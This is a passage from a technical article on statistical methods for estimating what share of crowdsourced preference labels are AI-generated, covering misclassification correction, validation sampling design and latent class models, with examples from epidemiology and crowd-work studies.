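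A correction can also make a plausible estimate worse. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and a correction reduces the bias but increases the variance. Greiner and Gardner (2000) warned in *Application of diagnostic tests in veterinary epidemiologic studies* that uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity often limits these methods. In the invented data set, the correction is clearly worthwhile, since it replaces an error of 8.5 points with a standard error of 2.5. If π were 10%, however, the raw flagged share would be 10.5%, with a typical error of 0.6 points, while the corrected estimate would have a typical error of two points. The raw share is more accurate whenever π is between roughly 7% and 16%, but the owner cannot use this range to choose an estimate without already knowing π.

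A worked example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how much the correction can increase uncertainty. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4% but raises its standard error from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which another study had estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

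*Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025) reviewed 314 surveys of coronavirus antibodies and found that about three quarters did not correct for test errors. Of the 122 uncorrected surveys that reported the test's error rates, 60% were probably within one percentage point of the right answer. However, the median specificity in the review was 99.6%, and a detector of machine-made labels may not be that good.

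### AI-written summaries on Prolific

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the Prolific study that estimated AI use at about a third, compared three ways to calculate prevalence from a classifier's output. The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-generated.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9% to 40.1% |
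| Adjust the probabilities to match observed frequencies, then average them | 35.2% | 29.8% to 40.6% |
| Correct the count for the classifier's error rates | 35.4% | 27.8% to 43.0% |

The error correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula written in regression notation. It changes the estimate little because the classifier seemed very accurate, and the figures imply a J of about 0.94. The estimates from the calibrated probabilities and the corrected count differ by only 0.2 points, but this agreement is weak confirmation because both come from the same classifier and training texts.

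Both methods also have weaknesses that the intervals do not reflect. The researchers took the error rates from the training data, on which a classifier usually does better than on new texts. The corrected interval is only about 7% wider than the raw one, as one would expect if they divided by J and treated the error rates as exact. Like the calibration estimator, the averaged probabilities depend on how common AI text was in the calibration texts. Two thirds of the researchers' 2,164 texts of known origin were AI-generated, about twice the share they then estimated among the workers. This difference matters little if the classifier is nearly certain about most summaries, but it would push the estimate up where the classifier is in doubt.

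Changing the detector had a larger effect than changing the method. According to the study's preprint, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 28.5% of the same summaries, almost five percentage points below the raw share flagged by the researchers' own classifier.

Data on workers' copying and pasting help check the estimate. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of those by workers who hadn't. Some workers in the second group may have retyped an AI summary, but assume that all the flags in that group were mistakes and that the classifier wrongly flags 9% of all human-written summaries. Even under this fairly harsh assumption, with a sensitivity of 94%, the estimate falls only from roughly a third to (0.333 − 0.09) / (0.94 − 0.09), or about 29%.

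In a second experiment, the researchers compared the classifier with two other signs of AI use. Among workers who faced no restrictions, the classifier's average probability of AI use was 27.6%, while 15.8% admitted using AI and 10.9% either finished impossibly fast or pasted in line breaks typical of ChatGPT's website. All three figures could be consistent with the same π, because the methods have different sensitivities. If the last method never flags work done without AI, 10.9% is a lower bound on π, apart from sampling error, whatever the method's sensitivity.

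### A detector with no observed errors

The Prolific-funded study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looks like an easier case. According to Retraction Watch, Prolific's check correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 1, the flagged share would equal the prevalence. The researchers then applied the check to 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% everywhere else.

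The check made no errors in 124 surveys, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. A check that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would make no mistakes on 124 of them about one time in 20, since 0.976 to the power of 124 is about 0.05. At a 2.4% false-positive rate, 400 people with no AI agents among them would produce about ten flags. A flagged share of 1% is only four flags, so the low figures are compatible with no agents. For four flags in 400, Lang and Reiczigel's method gives an interval from 0 to about 2.6%.

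A false-positive rate of 2.4% is too low to explain the results from Mechanical Turk, where the lower figure was 11%, even allowing for sampling error, unless the check errs much more often on Mechanical Turk workers than on the highly rated Prolific participants used to test it. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the Mechanical Turk figures leaves between 9% and 14% of respondents.

But the flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk may not have been AI agents. The check tests for automated activity of any kind. The flagged surveys showed poor comprehension and inconsistent answers, while the chatbots the researchers tried did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that most of the flagged respondents were probably scripted bots. π is then the share of automated responses, and the share produced by AI could be close to zero even on Mechanical Turk.

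The sensitivity is also less certain than 125 out of 125 suggests. The AI surveys came from only five agents, including one that Prolific built to avoid detection. Running each agent 25 times shows how reliably the check catches those five, but provides much less evidence about agents Prolific hasn't tested. If the check caught only half of the agents in use, the true prevalence would be about twice the estimate.

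Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also measured a false-alarm rate of 2.4% in person, but theirs is an observed rate, not an upper limit. Correcting for that rate, and assuming perfect sensitivity, reduces their lowest figure for any platform by more than a third, from 6% to about 4%, but their highest only from 41% to 40%.

### Estimating the share from written comments

When annotators write comments, an owner can estimate π without classifying any single comment. Suppose that a certain word appears in 1% of human comments and 6% of chatbot comments. If it appears in 2.5% of the comments in the data set, then

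π = (0.025 − 0.01) / (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.30.

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with the word as the detector. On its own, the word is a terrible one, with a J of 0.05, but thousands of words together can give a precise answer. The general method treats the comments as a mixture of two kinds of text. If P(x) is the probability that a person would write comment x, and Q(x) the probability that a chatbot would, the probability of seeing x in the data is

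(1 − π)P(x) + πQ(x).

The owner estimates P and Q from comments of known origin, multiplies this expression over all the comments, and chooses the π that maximizes the product. A comment that either source could have written has little effect on the estimate, whereas a classifier with a fixed threshold would count it as one or the other.

Liang and colleagues used this approach in 2024 on peer reviews for AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The same group later applied it to scientific papers, consumer complaints and corporate press releases. Kobak and colleagues worked without samples of AI text, looking instead for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier trends predicted. Their method gives a minimum for AI use rather than an estimate of π.

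For preference labels, the method needs written justifications, because a bare choice between A and B is in effect a one-word text. In the invented data set, the win rates give the correct machine-made share, (0.556 − 0.52) / (0.64 − 0.52) = 0.30, but this calculation requires the human win rate, which the owner is trying to find.

The comment justifying a label may not come from the same source as the label. An annotator may compare the answers carefully, choose B and ask a chatbot to explain why, which gives a human label with an AI-generated comment. Another may copy a chatbot's choice and type a short reason for it. The mixture method measures only the share of AI-written comments, so the owner needs separate evidence about how often the comment and the label come from the same source.

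The reference texts can also become outdated. P should describe how the annotators write now, but people may have picked up words that chatbots use often since an older sample was collected. Q should describe the output of the chatbots annotators actually use, with the prompts they give. If annotators tell a chatbot to write casually and make a few typing errors, reference comments produced with a plain prompt will differ from the ones they submit, and the estimate of π will probably be too low.

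## Designing a validation subsample

To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, the owner has to establish the truth about some labels by a better and more expensive method. Before choosing those labels, the owner has to decide whether "the truth" means who made each label or what a person would have chosen without AI.

### Provenance or preference

The owner can validate provenance by finding out whether a person or a machine made each label in the subsample. This gives the detector's error rates and, if the subsample is random, a direct estimate of π. The owner can validate the label itself by having people judge the same comparisons again without AI, which requires no detector. If supervised annotators from the same pool re-judged 600 random comparisons from the invented data set, about 52% of their choices would favor A, whatever the value of π.

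However, an estimate from 600 judgments has a standard error of two percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from 48% to 56% and just includes the contaminated win rate of 55.6%. Matching the half-point standard error of the full data set would take 10,000 new judgments, about as many as the full data set contains. Estimators that combine the new judgments with the recorded labels need fewer new judgments.

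Re-annotation also brings in ordinary disagreement between people, so the owner can't treat the number of contradicted labels as a count of bad labels. The target label is the assigned annotator's own, and a colleague may honestly choose the other answer. If two unaided people disagree on a quarter of comparisons, re-annotating all 7,000 human labels would contradict about 1,750 of them, even though none of those is an error. In a win rate, the disagreements cancel out if both groups of annotators come from the same pool.

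*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to correct AI judges' scores, and assumes that people agree or that some protocol has settled their disagreements. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but for matters of taste, a majority vote would measure something other than the target label. Asking the original annotator again comes closer, but people contradict themselves, and an annotator who used a chatbot may remember its choice.

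A data owner who needs only one corrected win rate can validate the labels without checking whether a person or a machine produced them. Someone who buys many data sets benefits more from checking provenance, because a detector's error rates may be reusable across them. A supervised labeling session can serve both purposes, since it produces a fresh judgment of the comparison and a known human label that can be used to test the detector.

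### Where the truth comes from

An annotator working in a room without a phone or a chatbot certainly produces human labels, which is why Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used in-person participants. But supervision may change the behavior that the detector measures. People who know they are being watched may read more slowly and write longer comments, so a specificity measured on them may not hold when the same people work at home at the end of a long shift.

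Screen recordings and keystroke logs capture ordinary work but not AI use on a nearby phone, so they can confirm AI use much more easily than they can rule it out. The owner also can't use a log to check a detector that relies on the same log, because errors in the log would affect both the check and the detector.

Nutrition researchers often check a measure against a reference that may share its errors. Shaw, Deffner and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiologic analyses with error-prone exposures*, looked at 26 studies that calibrated self-reported diet against a reference. In 14 of them the reference was another self-report or a food record, and only five used a biological marker. People who understate their eating on one questionnaire probably do so on the next, which makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. Similarly, two text detectors that both look for typical chatbot phrases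 would make some of the same mistakes, so checking one against the other would overstate its accuracy.

Labels collected before chatbots were common are another source of known human data, but they can be used to measure only a detector's specificity, not its sensitivity. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took their human answers from three surveys that predate 2020. However, old labels usually come from different tasks and may lack the timing or keystroke data that the detector needs. Wang and his coauthors also built a detector that compares each respondent with five known humans. For that detector at least, choosing people who had done the right task mattered as much as being certain they were human. Its performance fell only slightly when one of the five was actually an AI, but noticeably when the five came from a different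 survey.

The owner can also plant machine-made labels by having staff use a chatbot to do the labeling. Planted labels are cheap, but they measure sensitivity only to the behavior the staff imitated. Wang and colleagues generated AI survey responses in several ways and scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI response above a random human one (0.5 is guessing). When a chatbot wrote answers from the question alone, the best existing detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, most scores fell between 0.50 and 0.65.

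Suppose half the machine-made labels in the invented data set come from annotators pasting the question into a chatbot, and half from browser agents. The detector catches 90% of the pasted labels and 30% of the agent labels, which gives the overall sensitivity of 60%. An owner who plants only pasted labels will measure a sensitivity of 90% and estimate π as 0.165 / 0.85, or 19%, instead of 30%. Planting more labels of the same kind would only make the owner more confident in the 19%. Planting only agent labels would give an estimate of 66%. Planting both kinds shows the range, but to combine the two sensitivities the owner must know how common each behavior is among real annotators.

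Confessions and confirmed dismissals involve real annotators, but they are a biased sample. If reviewers investigate only annotators the detector has flagged, every confirmed AI user has a flag, and the measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many users the detector misses. Confessions avoid this circularity, but Xu and Malkin found that many AI users don't confess. These cases are better used to learn how annotators use AI, so that staff can plant realistic labels.

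A validation subsample that combines planted machine-made labels with old human ones is easy to assemble, but it may make a detector look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this a case-control design. They collect sick and healthy people separately and test the diagnostic tool on both groups. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* found that, of the design features it examined, this one was associated with the largest overestimates of performance, and that 19.2% of the validation studies used it. The overestimates probably occur because such samples contain clear cases and few doubtful ones. For preference labels, the missing cases would be those in which an annotator read both answers and then asked a chatbot.

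### Choosing the labels

A validation sample is internal if it is part of the data set being corrected, and external if it comes from elsewhere, such as an older project or a set of planted labels. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) points out that researchers often use external samples because internal ones are costly, but that the results are biased if the two settings have different error patterns.

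An internal sample should be random, with a known chance of selection for every label. The simplest version gives all labels the same chance. In a study of malaria tests in Kenya, *Novel application of one-step pooled molecular testing and maximum likelihood approaches*, the researchers drew 200 of their 934 pooled samples this way and used them to measure the test's errors. Labels that reviewers found suspicious can't be used as the random sample, because their chances of being noticed are unknown.

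Missing results can undo the benefits of random selection. Suppose the owner selects 600 labels, but the annotators who submitted 120 of them refuse to share their screen recordings. If 96 of the remaining 480 are machine-made, the obvious estimate of π is 20%. The true share of the 600 could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, depending on how many of the missing 120 are machine-made, and annotators who submitted machine-made labels are more likely to refuse.

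How the owner selects labels also determines which error rates the sample can provide, as *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) emphasizes:

| How the owner selects labels | What the raw counts estimate correctly |
|---|---|
| At random from the data set | Sensitivity, specificity, π and the share of flags that are correct |
| Separately from flagged and unflagged labels | The machine-made share of each group |
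| Separately from known human and known machine-made labels | Sensitivity and specificity |

Sampling flagged and unflagged labels separately is a two-phase design: the owner runs the detector on everything and then pays to establish the truth for some labels in each group. It is attractive when contamination is rare. At a π of 5%, a random sample of 600 would contain only about 30 machine-made labels, too few to measure sensitivity well. But the raw counts from a two-phase sample can be very misleading. If the owner validates 300 flagged and 300 unflagged labels from the invented data set, the expected results are:

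| | Machine-made | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 251 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 254 |

Unweighted, these counts give a sensitivity of 251 / 297, or 85%, and a specificity of 254 / 303, or 84%. The true values are 60% and 95%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then puts π at about 8% instead of 30%. The error arises because half the sample is flagged, compared with 21.5% of the data set. To correct it, the owner weights each sampled label by the number of labels it represents in the data set, which is 2,150 / 300, or about 7, for a flagged label and 7,850 / 300, or about 26, for an unflagged one. The weighted counts give the true values of 60% and 95%.

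Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) built a free calculator, described in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, because they kept finding the mistake in their own and their collaborators' work on medical records. In their example, weighting lowers the estimated sensitivity from 94% to 62%.

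### A validation study of hepatitis C records

The same difficulty arises in a validation study of patient records. In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how many of 3,773 patients at a community health center had chronic hepatitis C. The electronic records of 77 patients had a diagnostic code for the infection, and the researchers confirmed 47 of these cases by reviewing charts and contacting patients. They didn't know how many of the patients without a code were infected, so they used data from 341 uncoded patients who had taken a test after the center introduced universal screening. Five of the 341 were infected.

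Goldstein and colleagues reported that the code had a sensitivity of 90% (47 of 52 infections) and a specificity of 92% in these 418 people. The sample includes every coded patient, but its 341 uncoded people represent 3,696. If the same share of those 3,696 were infected, the code missed about 54 infections, which lowers its sensitivity to 46% (47 of about 101) and raises its specificity to 99%. Putting the reported values into the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a prevalence of −7%. Goldstein and colleagues instead estimated prevalence from the infected shares of coded and uncoded patients, which this kind of sampling does not distort, and got 2.6%.

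The 46% estimate is uncertain because it depends on five infections, and sampling error alone would allow a sensitivity between about 27% and 73%. The researchers also had to assume that the borrowed patients resembled the others, although only 341 of the 1,445 people in the later group had a test result. An owner of preference labels should expect the same problem with unflagged labels, which are so numerous that a few machine-made ones in the sample largely determine the estimated sensitivity.

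Sampling by flag does not always improve the estimate of π. With 600 validated labels and a true π of 30%, a simple random sample combined with the detector gives a standard error of 1.5 points, while a sample of 300 flagged and 300 unflagged labels gives 1.7. When π is 5%, both designs give about 0.8, and the best split between flagged and unflagged labels gives 0.7. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* similarly found little benefit from stratified sampling when researchers use waist circumference as a proxy for abdominal fat. Oversampling flagged labels makes more sense if the owner also wants to know how many flags are correct, for instance before dismissing anyone.

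### What carries over to another data set

The sensitivity of a detector concerns only machine-made labels and the specificity only human ones, so neither depends directly on how common machine-made labels are. The share of flags that are correct depends on the numbers of both. If π in the invented data set were 5%, with the same detector, that share would fall by more than half:

| | π = 30% | π = 5% |
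|---|---|---|
| Machine-made labels flagged | 1,800 | 300 |
| Human labels flagged | 350 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 84% | 39% |
| Share of unflagged labels that are machine-made | 15% | 2% |

A vendor who measured the 84% on a heavily contaminated project and applied it to a cleaner one would expect one flag in six to be wrong, when three in five are. Goldstein and colleagues similarly warn that the share of patients with their diagnostic code who are infected with hepatitis C would probably be different at a syringe exchange, where the infection is far more common.

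Sensitivity and specificity can change between data sets too, if the labels or the annotators differ. Suppose the detector catches 80% of machine-made labels with a written comment but 40% of those without one. Its sensitivity is 60% in a validation set where half the labels have comments, but 44% in a data set where only a tenth do. If the true π in that data set is 30%, an owner who still uses 60% will estimate it as 21%.

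Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging External Validation Data*, propose two remedies for such differences. The simpler is to standardize, here by measuring sensitivity separately with and without comments, then averaging the two values, weighted by the proportions in the new data set (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.44). The other is to model the outcome iteratively. Both remedies work only if the owner recorded the relevant difference in each data set. If annotators switched to a new chatbot, there would probably be no record of it.

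An error in specificity can bias the estimate of π especially badly because it applies to all the human labels. If the true specificity in the invented data set were 90% and the owner used 95%, the estimate would be 36% when π was 30%, and 14% when π was 5%. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. Liu (2026), in *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys*, simulated surveys in which the specificity of the depression questionnaire differed from the value measured in validation, and found substantial bias even in the larger samples. External error rates are therefore safest when the owner can check at least a small random sample of the new data.

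### Dividing 600 validations

The STRATOS initiative, an international collaboration of biostatisticians, publishes guidance on correcting measurement error in observational studies. The first part, *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* by Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, outlines the extra studies that researchers need to make these corrections and methods for choosing their size. Researchers often neglect this planning. In a sample of 51 dietary studies, Shaw and colleagues found that 46 made no correction for measurement error and that none had adjusted its design to allow for it.

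Suppose that an owner can afford 600 validations, divided between known machine-made labels (m) and known human ones (r). In the variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the uncertainty about sensitivity matters more when π is high and the uncertainty about specificity more when π is low. If both kinds of label cost the same, the variance is smallest when

m / r = π√(Se(1 − Se)) / [(1 − π)√(Sp(1 − Sp))].

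For the invented data set the ratio is 0.147 / 0.153, which gives 294 machine-made and 306 human labels. If π were 5%, the best division would be 63 and 537, because nearly all the labels would be human and false alarms would be the main problem. The owner doesn't know π in advance, however, so it is worth checking what happens if the guess is wrong:

| Machine-made / human labels | Standard error if π = 30% | Standard error if π = 5% |
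|---|---|---|
| 294 / 306 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 / 400 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 63 / 537 | 3.7 points | 1.8 points |

Dividing the labels 200 to 400 is close to the best choice in both cases, though never the best. The division tailored to a π of 5% does badly if π is 30%. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of disease surveillance, likewise found that optimized designs depend heavily on their assumptions.

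Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten labels of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. But if the detector's specificity is 95%, there is a 60% chance that a pilot with ten human labels will contain no false alarms, which would suggest that the detector never makes one. Lee and colleagues guard against this by adding the extra correct result and extra error from Lang and Reiczigel's method. A larger pilot of perhaps 50 labels of each kind would still leave most of the budget to divide.

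The two kinds of label rarely cost the same, since a supervised human label takes an annotator's time and a planted machine-made one takes a chatbot a few seconds. In Liu's method, the best number of each kind is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance contribution to its unit cost. If a human label costs four times as much as a machine-made one, the best ratio of machine-made to human labels is twice what it would be at equal costs.

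Too few validations can make the desired precision impossible to achieve. The validation study that Liu started from included 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. With those numbers, the 95% interval could never be narrower than ±2.9 points, however many people the survey recruited. Liu was aiming for ±2 points. The best design under Liu's assumed costs included 240 people with depression and 4,538 without. For the invented data set, 600 validations give an interval of about ±4.6 points at best, and narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 1,660.

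### Fifty labels per worker

These calculations treat every validation as independent. In practice, an owner might get the 600 labels by supervising or investigating 12 workers who each produced 50, and one worker's labels tend to resemble each other. Someone who habitually writes comments in another program and pastes them in will keep triggering false alarms, so the owner learns little from that worker's labels after the first few.

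Survey statisticians measure this resemblance by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if labels from one worker are no more alike than labels from different workers, and 1 if they are all the same. With b labels per worker, the variance increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(b − 1).

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 600 labels from 12 workers, the results are:

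| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 50 | 12 |

Liu assumed a ρ of 0.03 for depression among people surveyed in the same cluster. For annotators, ρ may well be higher, because working habits differ from person to person. Even at a ρ of 0.1, the standard error of π with 200 machine-made and 400 human labels rises from 2.5 to 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%.

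The problem is worst when the owner estimates π directly from a random sample and each annotator uses AI for either every label or none. In that case ρ for provenance is 1, so 50 labels from each of 12 workers are only as informative as 12 independent labels. The estimated machine-made share then has a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 600 independent labels. One label from each of 100 workers would be much more informative. Planted labels have a similar weakness if a few staff members produce all of them with the same chatbot and prompt.

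The remedy is to use more workers and fewer labels from each. With five labels from each of 120 workers and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is only 1.4, and the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 2.9 points. More workers also mean more recruitment and training. If adding a worker costs as much as validating k labels, the most efficient number of labels per worker is

b = √(k(1 − ρ) / ρ).

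If k is 20 and ρ is 0.1, this comes to about 13. The owner can estimate ρ from a pilot with several labels per worker. The confidence interval also has to reflect the clustering, so the owner can compute it by resampling whole workers instead of individual labels.

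## Estimating contamination from repeated labels when no truth is available

When an owner cannot establish the truth about even a small sample of labels, latent class analysis can still estimate error rates from how often several imperfect sources agree on an item's latent class. A latent class is a category that nobody observes directly, such as "infected" or "machine-made".

The method can answer two questions about preference labels, depending on the sources. If the sources are detectors, the latent class is whether a human or a machine produced each label, and π is the estimated share of machine-generated labels. If the sources are annotators who judged the same comparisons, the latent class is the right answer to each comparison, and the method estimates each annotator's accuracy. This second analysis reveals AI use only indirectly, if the annotators who use AI stand out from the rest.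 It also needs several labels per comparison, and the invented data set has only one.

### What agreement can reveal

A single detector gives the owner one number, the flagged share, but there are three unknowns: π, sensitivity and specificity. Two detectors run on the same labels produce four combinations of flags. Only three of their frequencies are free, because the four must add up to 100%, and there are now five unknowns. Three detectors give seven free frequencies and seven unknowns. Three detectors are therefore the minimum for a single data set unless the owner makes further assumptions, as *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains.

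In one example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and at least one saw it in 179. The latent class estimate of prevalence is 5.4%, or about 91 men. It implies that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases and wrongly flagged 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% of the men without the condition. The method doesn't require knowing which men had the condition, but the margin of error is wide, roughly 1% to 10% for the prevalence.

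The second reader looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the same data could arise if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes. Estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven frequencies, so no data remain to test which explanation is right.

### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard model for repeated judgments. The model was meant to estimate the error rates of people filling in medical records when the patient's true condition was unknown. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the chances of each recorded answer given each right answer. For a choice between A and B, the two unknowns are how often the annotator chooses A when A is right and how often they choose B when B is right.

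The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates these rates as follows:

1. Give each comparison a provisional answer, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix, along with p, the share of comparisons in which A is right.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that A is right in each comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, now counting a comparison with an 80% probability of A as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B.

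Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance of the observed votes if A is right, which is the product of the individual annotators' chances, and let b be the same product if B is right. Then

P(A is right) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first votes for A and the other two for B. Then a is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and b is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A has an 80% chance of being right, although a majority vote would have chosen B.

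The model assumes that every comparison has one right answer, so someone with unusual but sincere preferences gets the same high error rate as someone who clicks carelessly.

### Two detectors in two batches

An owner with only two detectors can use a second batch of labels in place of a third detector. This design comes from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). The two batches must have different contamination rates, and each detector must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The six unknowns are then two contamination rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. Each batch supplies three free frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns.

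Suppose that the first batch is the invented data set and the second is another 10,000 labels, of which 10% are machine-made. The first detector is the usual one, and a second has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The owner knows none of this and sees only the flags:

| Flagged by | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 1,475 | 525 |
| Only the first | 675 | 525 |
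| Only the second | 1,625 | 1,175 |
| Neither | 6,225 | 7,775 |

If a batch contained only human labels, or only machine-made ones, two detectors with independent errors would both flag the same label at a rate equal to the product of their separate flag rates. In the first batch the detectors flag 21.5% and 31% of labels, so that product is 0.215 × 0.31, or about 6.7%, but they both flag 14.75%. The excess arises because the batch mixes the two kinds of label, and it equals π(1 − π)J₁J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are the detectors' values of Youden's J. It is 0.08085 in the first batch and 0.03465 in the second.

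Now let π′ be the contamination rate of the second batch. Between the batches, the share flagged by the first detector differs by 0.11, which equals (π − π′)J₁. The share flagged by the second differs by 0.14, which equals (π − π′)J₂. Multiplying these gives (π − π′)²J₁J₂ = 0.0154. Dividing each excess by this number removes the detectors from the equations:

π(1 − π) / (π − π′)² = 5.25

π′(1 − π′) / (π − π′)² = 2.25

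The solution is π = 0.30 and π′ = 0.10. J₁ is therefore 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55, and the first detector's false alarm rate is 0.215 − 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.05. The same steps give the second detector's error rates.

The equations have a second, mirror-image solution, in which the contamination rates are 70% and 90% and the detectors flag human labels more often than machine-made ones. The owner can rule it out by assuming that the detectors are better than guessing.

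With 10,000 labels in each batch and independent flags, the standard error of π is about 1.3 percentage points, roughly half the standard error from 600 validation labels and one detector. But precision depends heavily on how much the batches differ. If the second batch were 25% machine-made, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and if it were 30%, the equations would have no unique solution. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, encountered this problem. The plan was to treat live and slaughtered animals as two populations, but their infection rates were similar, so the researchers merged them and relied on prior assumptions about the tests.

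Hui and Walter studied an easier case, in which 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a state sanatorium each took two skin tests for tuberculosis. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In another study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

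An owner might use labels from two vendors as the two batches, or labels on easy and difficult comparisons. But whatever makes AI use more common in one batch may also change how annotators use it, and then the detectors' sensitivity will differ between the batches too.

### When sources share their mistakes

Both models depend on conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true label, an error by one source must not make an error by another more or less likely. Hui and Walter thought this was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

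Suppose that both detectors in the example rely partly on pasted text, and so tend to catch the same machine-made labels. Both flag 54% of these labels, compared with the 48% (0.60 × 0.80) expected if they were independent. Neither detector is more sensitive than before, but the estimated sensitivities rise to 69% and 91%, and the estimate of π is 26% instead of 30%. The model still fits all six frequencies perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

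The problem is worse when the sources are annotators and some of them copy the same AI. Suppose three annotators label 1,000 comparisons, and A is the right answer in half of them. One annotator works honestly and is right 80% of the time. The other two copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the honest annotator's.

| | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three right | 560 |
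| Only the honest annotator right | 240 |
| Only the two copiers right | 140 |
| All three wrong | 60 |

The annotators who copy the chatbot always agree with each other, so they win every majority vote. The EM algorithm starts from those votes and calculates that the copiers are right 100% of the time and the honest annotator 62% of the time. It then stops, because these figures reproduce the data exactly. The algorithm therefore treats the chatbot's answers as correct, and the honest annotator looks like the one to dismiss, even though the honest annotator was right in 240 of the 380 comparisons where the two sides disagreed.

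Giving the model the annotators' real accuracies would not solve this. If the honest annotator chooses A and the two copiers choose B, the model calculates 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 for B. It favors B because it counts one chatbot's answer twice. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI annotators, two of them closely related.

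Copiers who use different chatbots are not independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators per item. On one data set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula for several labels from one worker, nine such models are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% expected of independent judges. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of this shortfall on any data set.

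With four or more sources, there are more observed frequencies than parameters, so the model's fit can be tested, but the usual tests can be misleading. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick people. Three standard checks identified the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of the simulated data sets and wrongly implicated the other two tests in 50% to 65%. Assuming independence typically inflated the estimated sensitivity of the dependent tests by about nine percentage points and made the disease look rarer than it was, as in the detector example.

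The model can include the dependence, but this adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that this left too little information for a unique estimate, and had to devise a procedure to limit the number of unknowns. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for AI models altogether, and the data then support only a range of values.

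### How far two real detectors disagree

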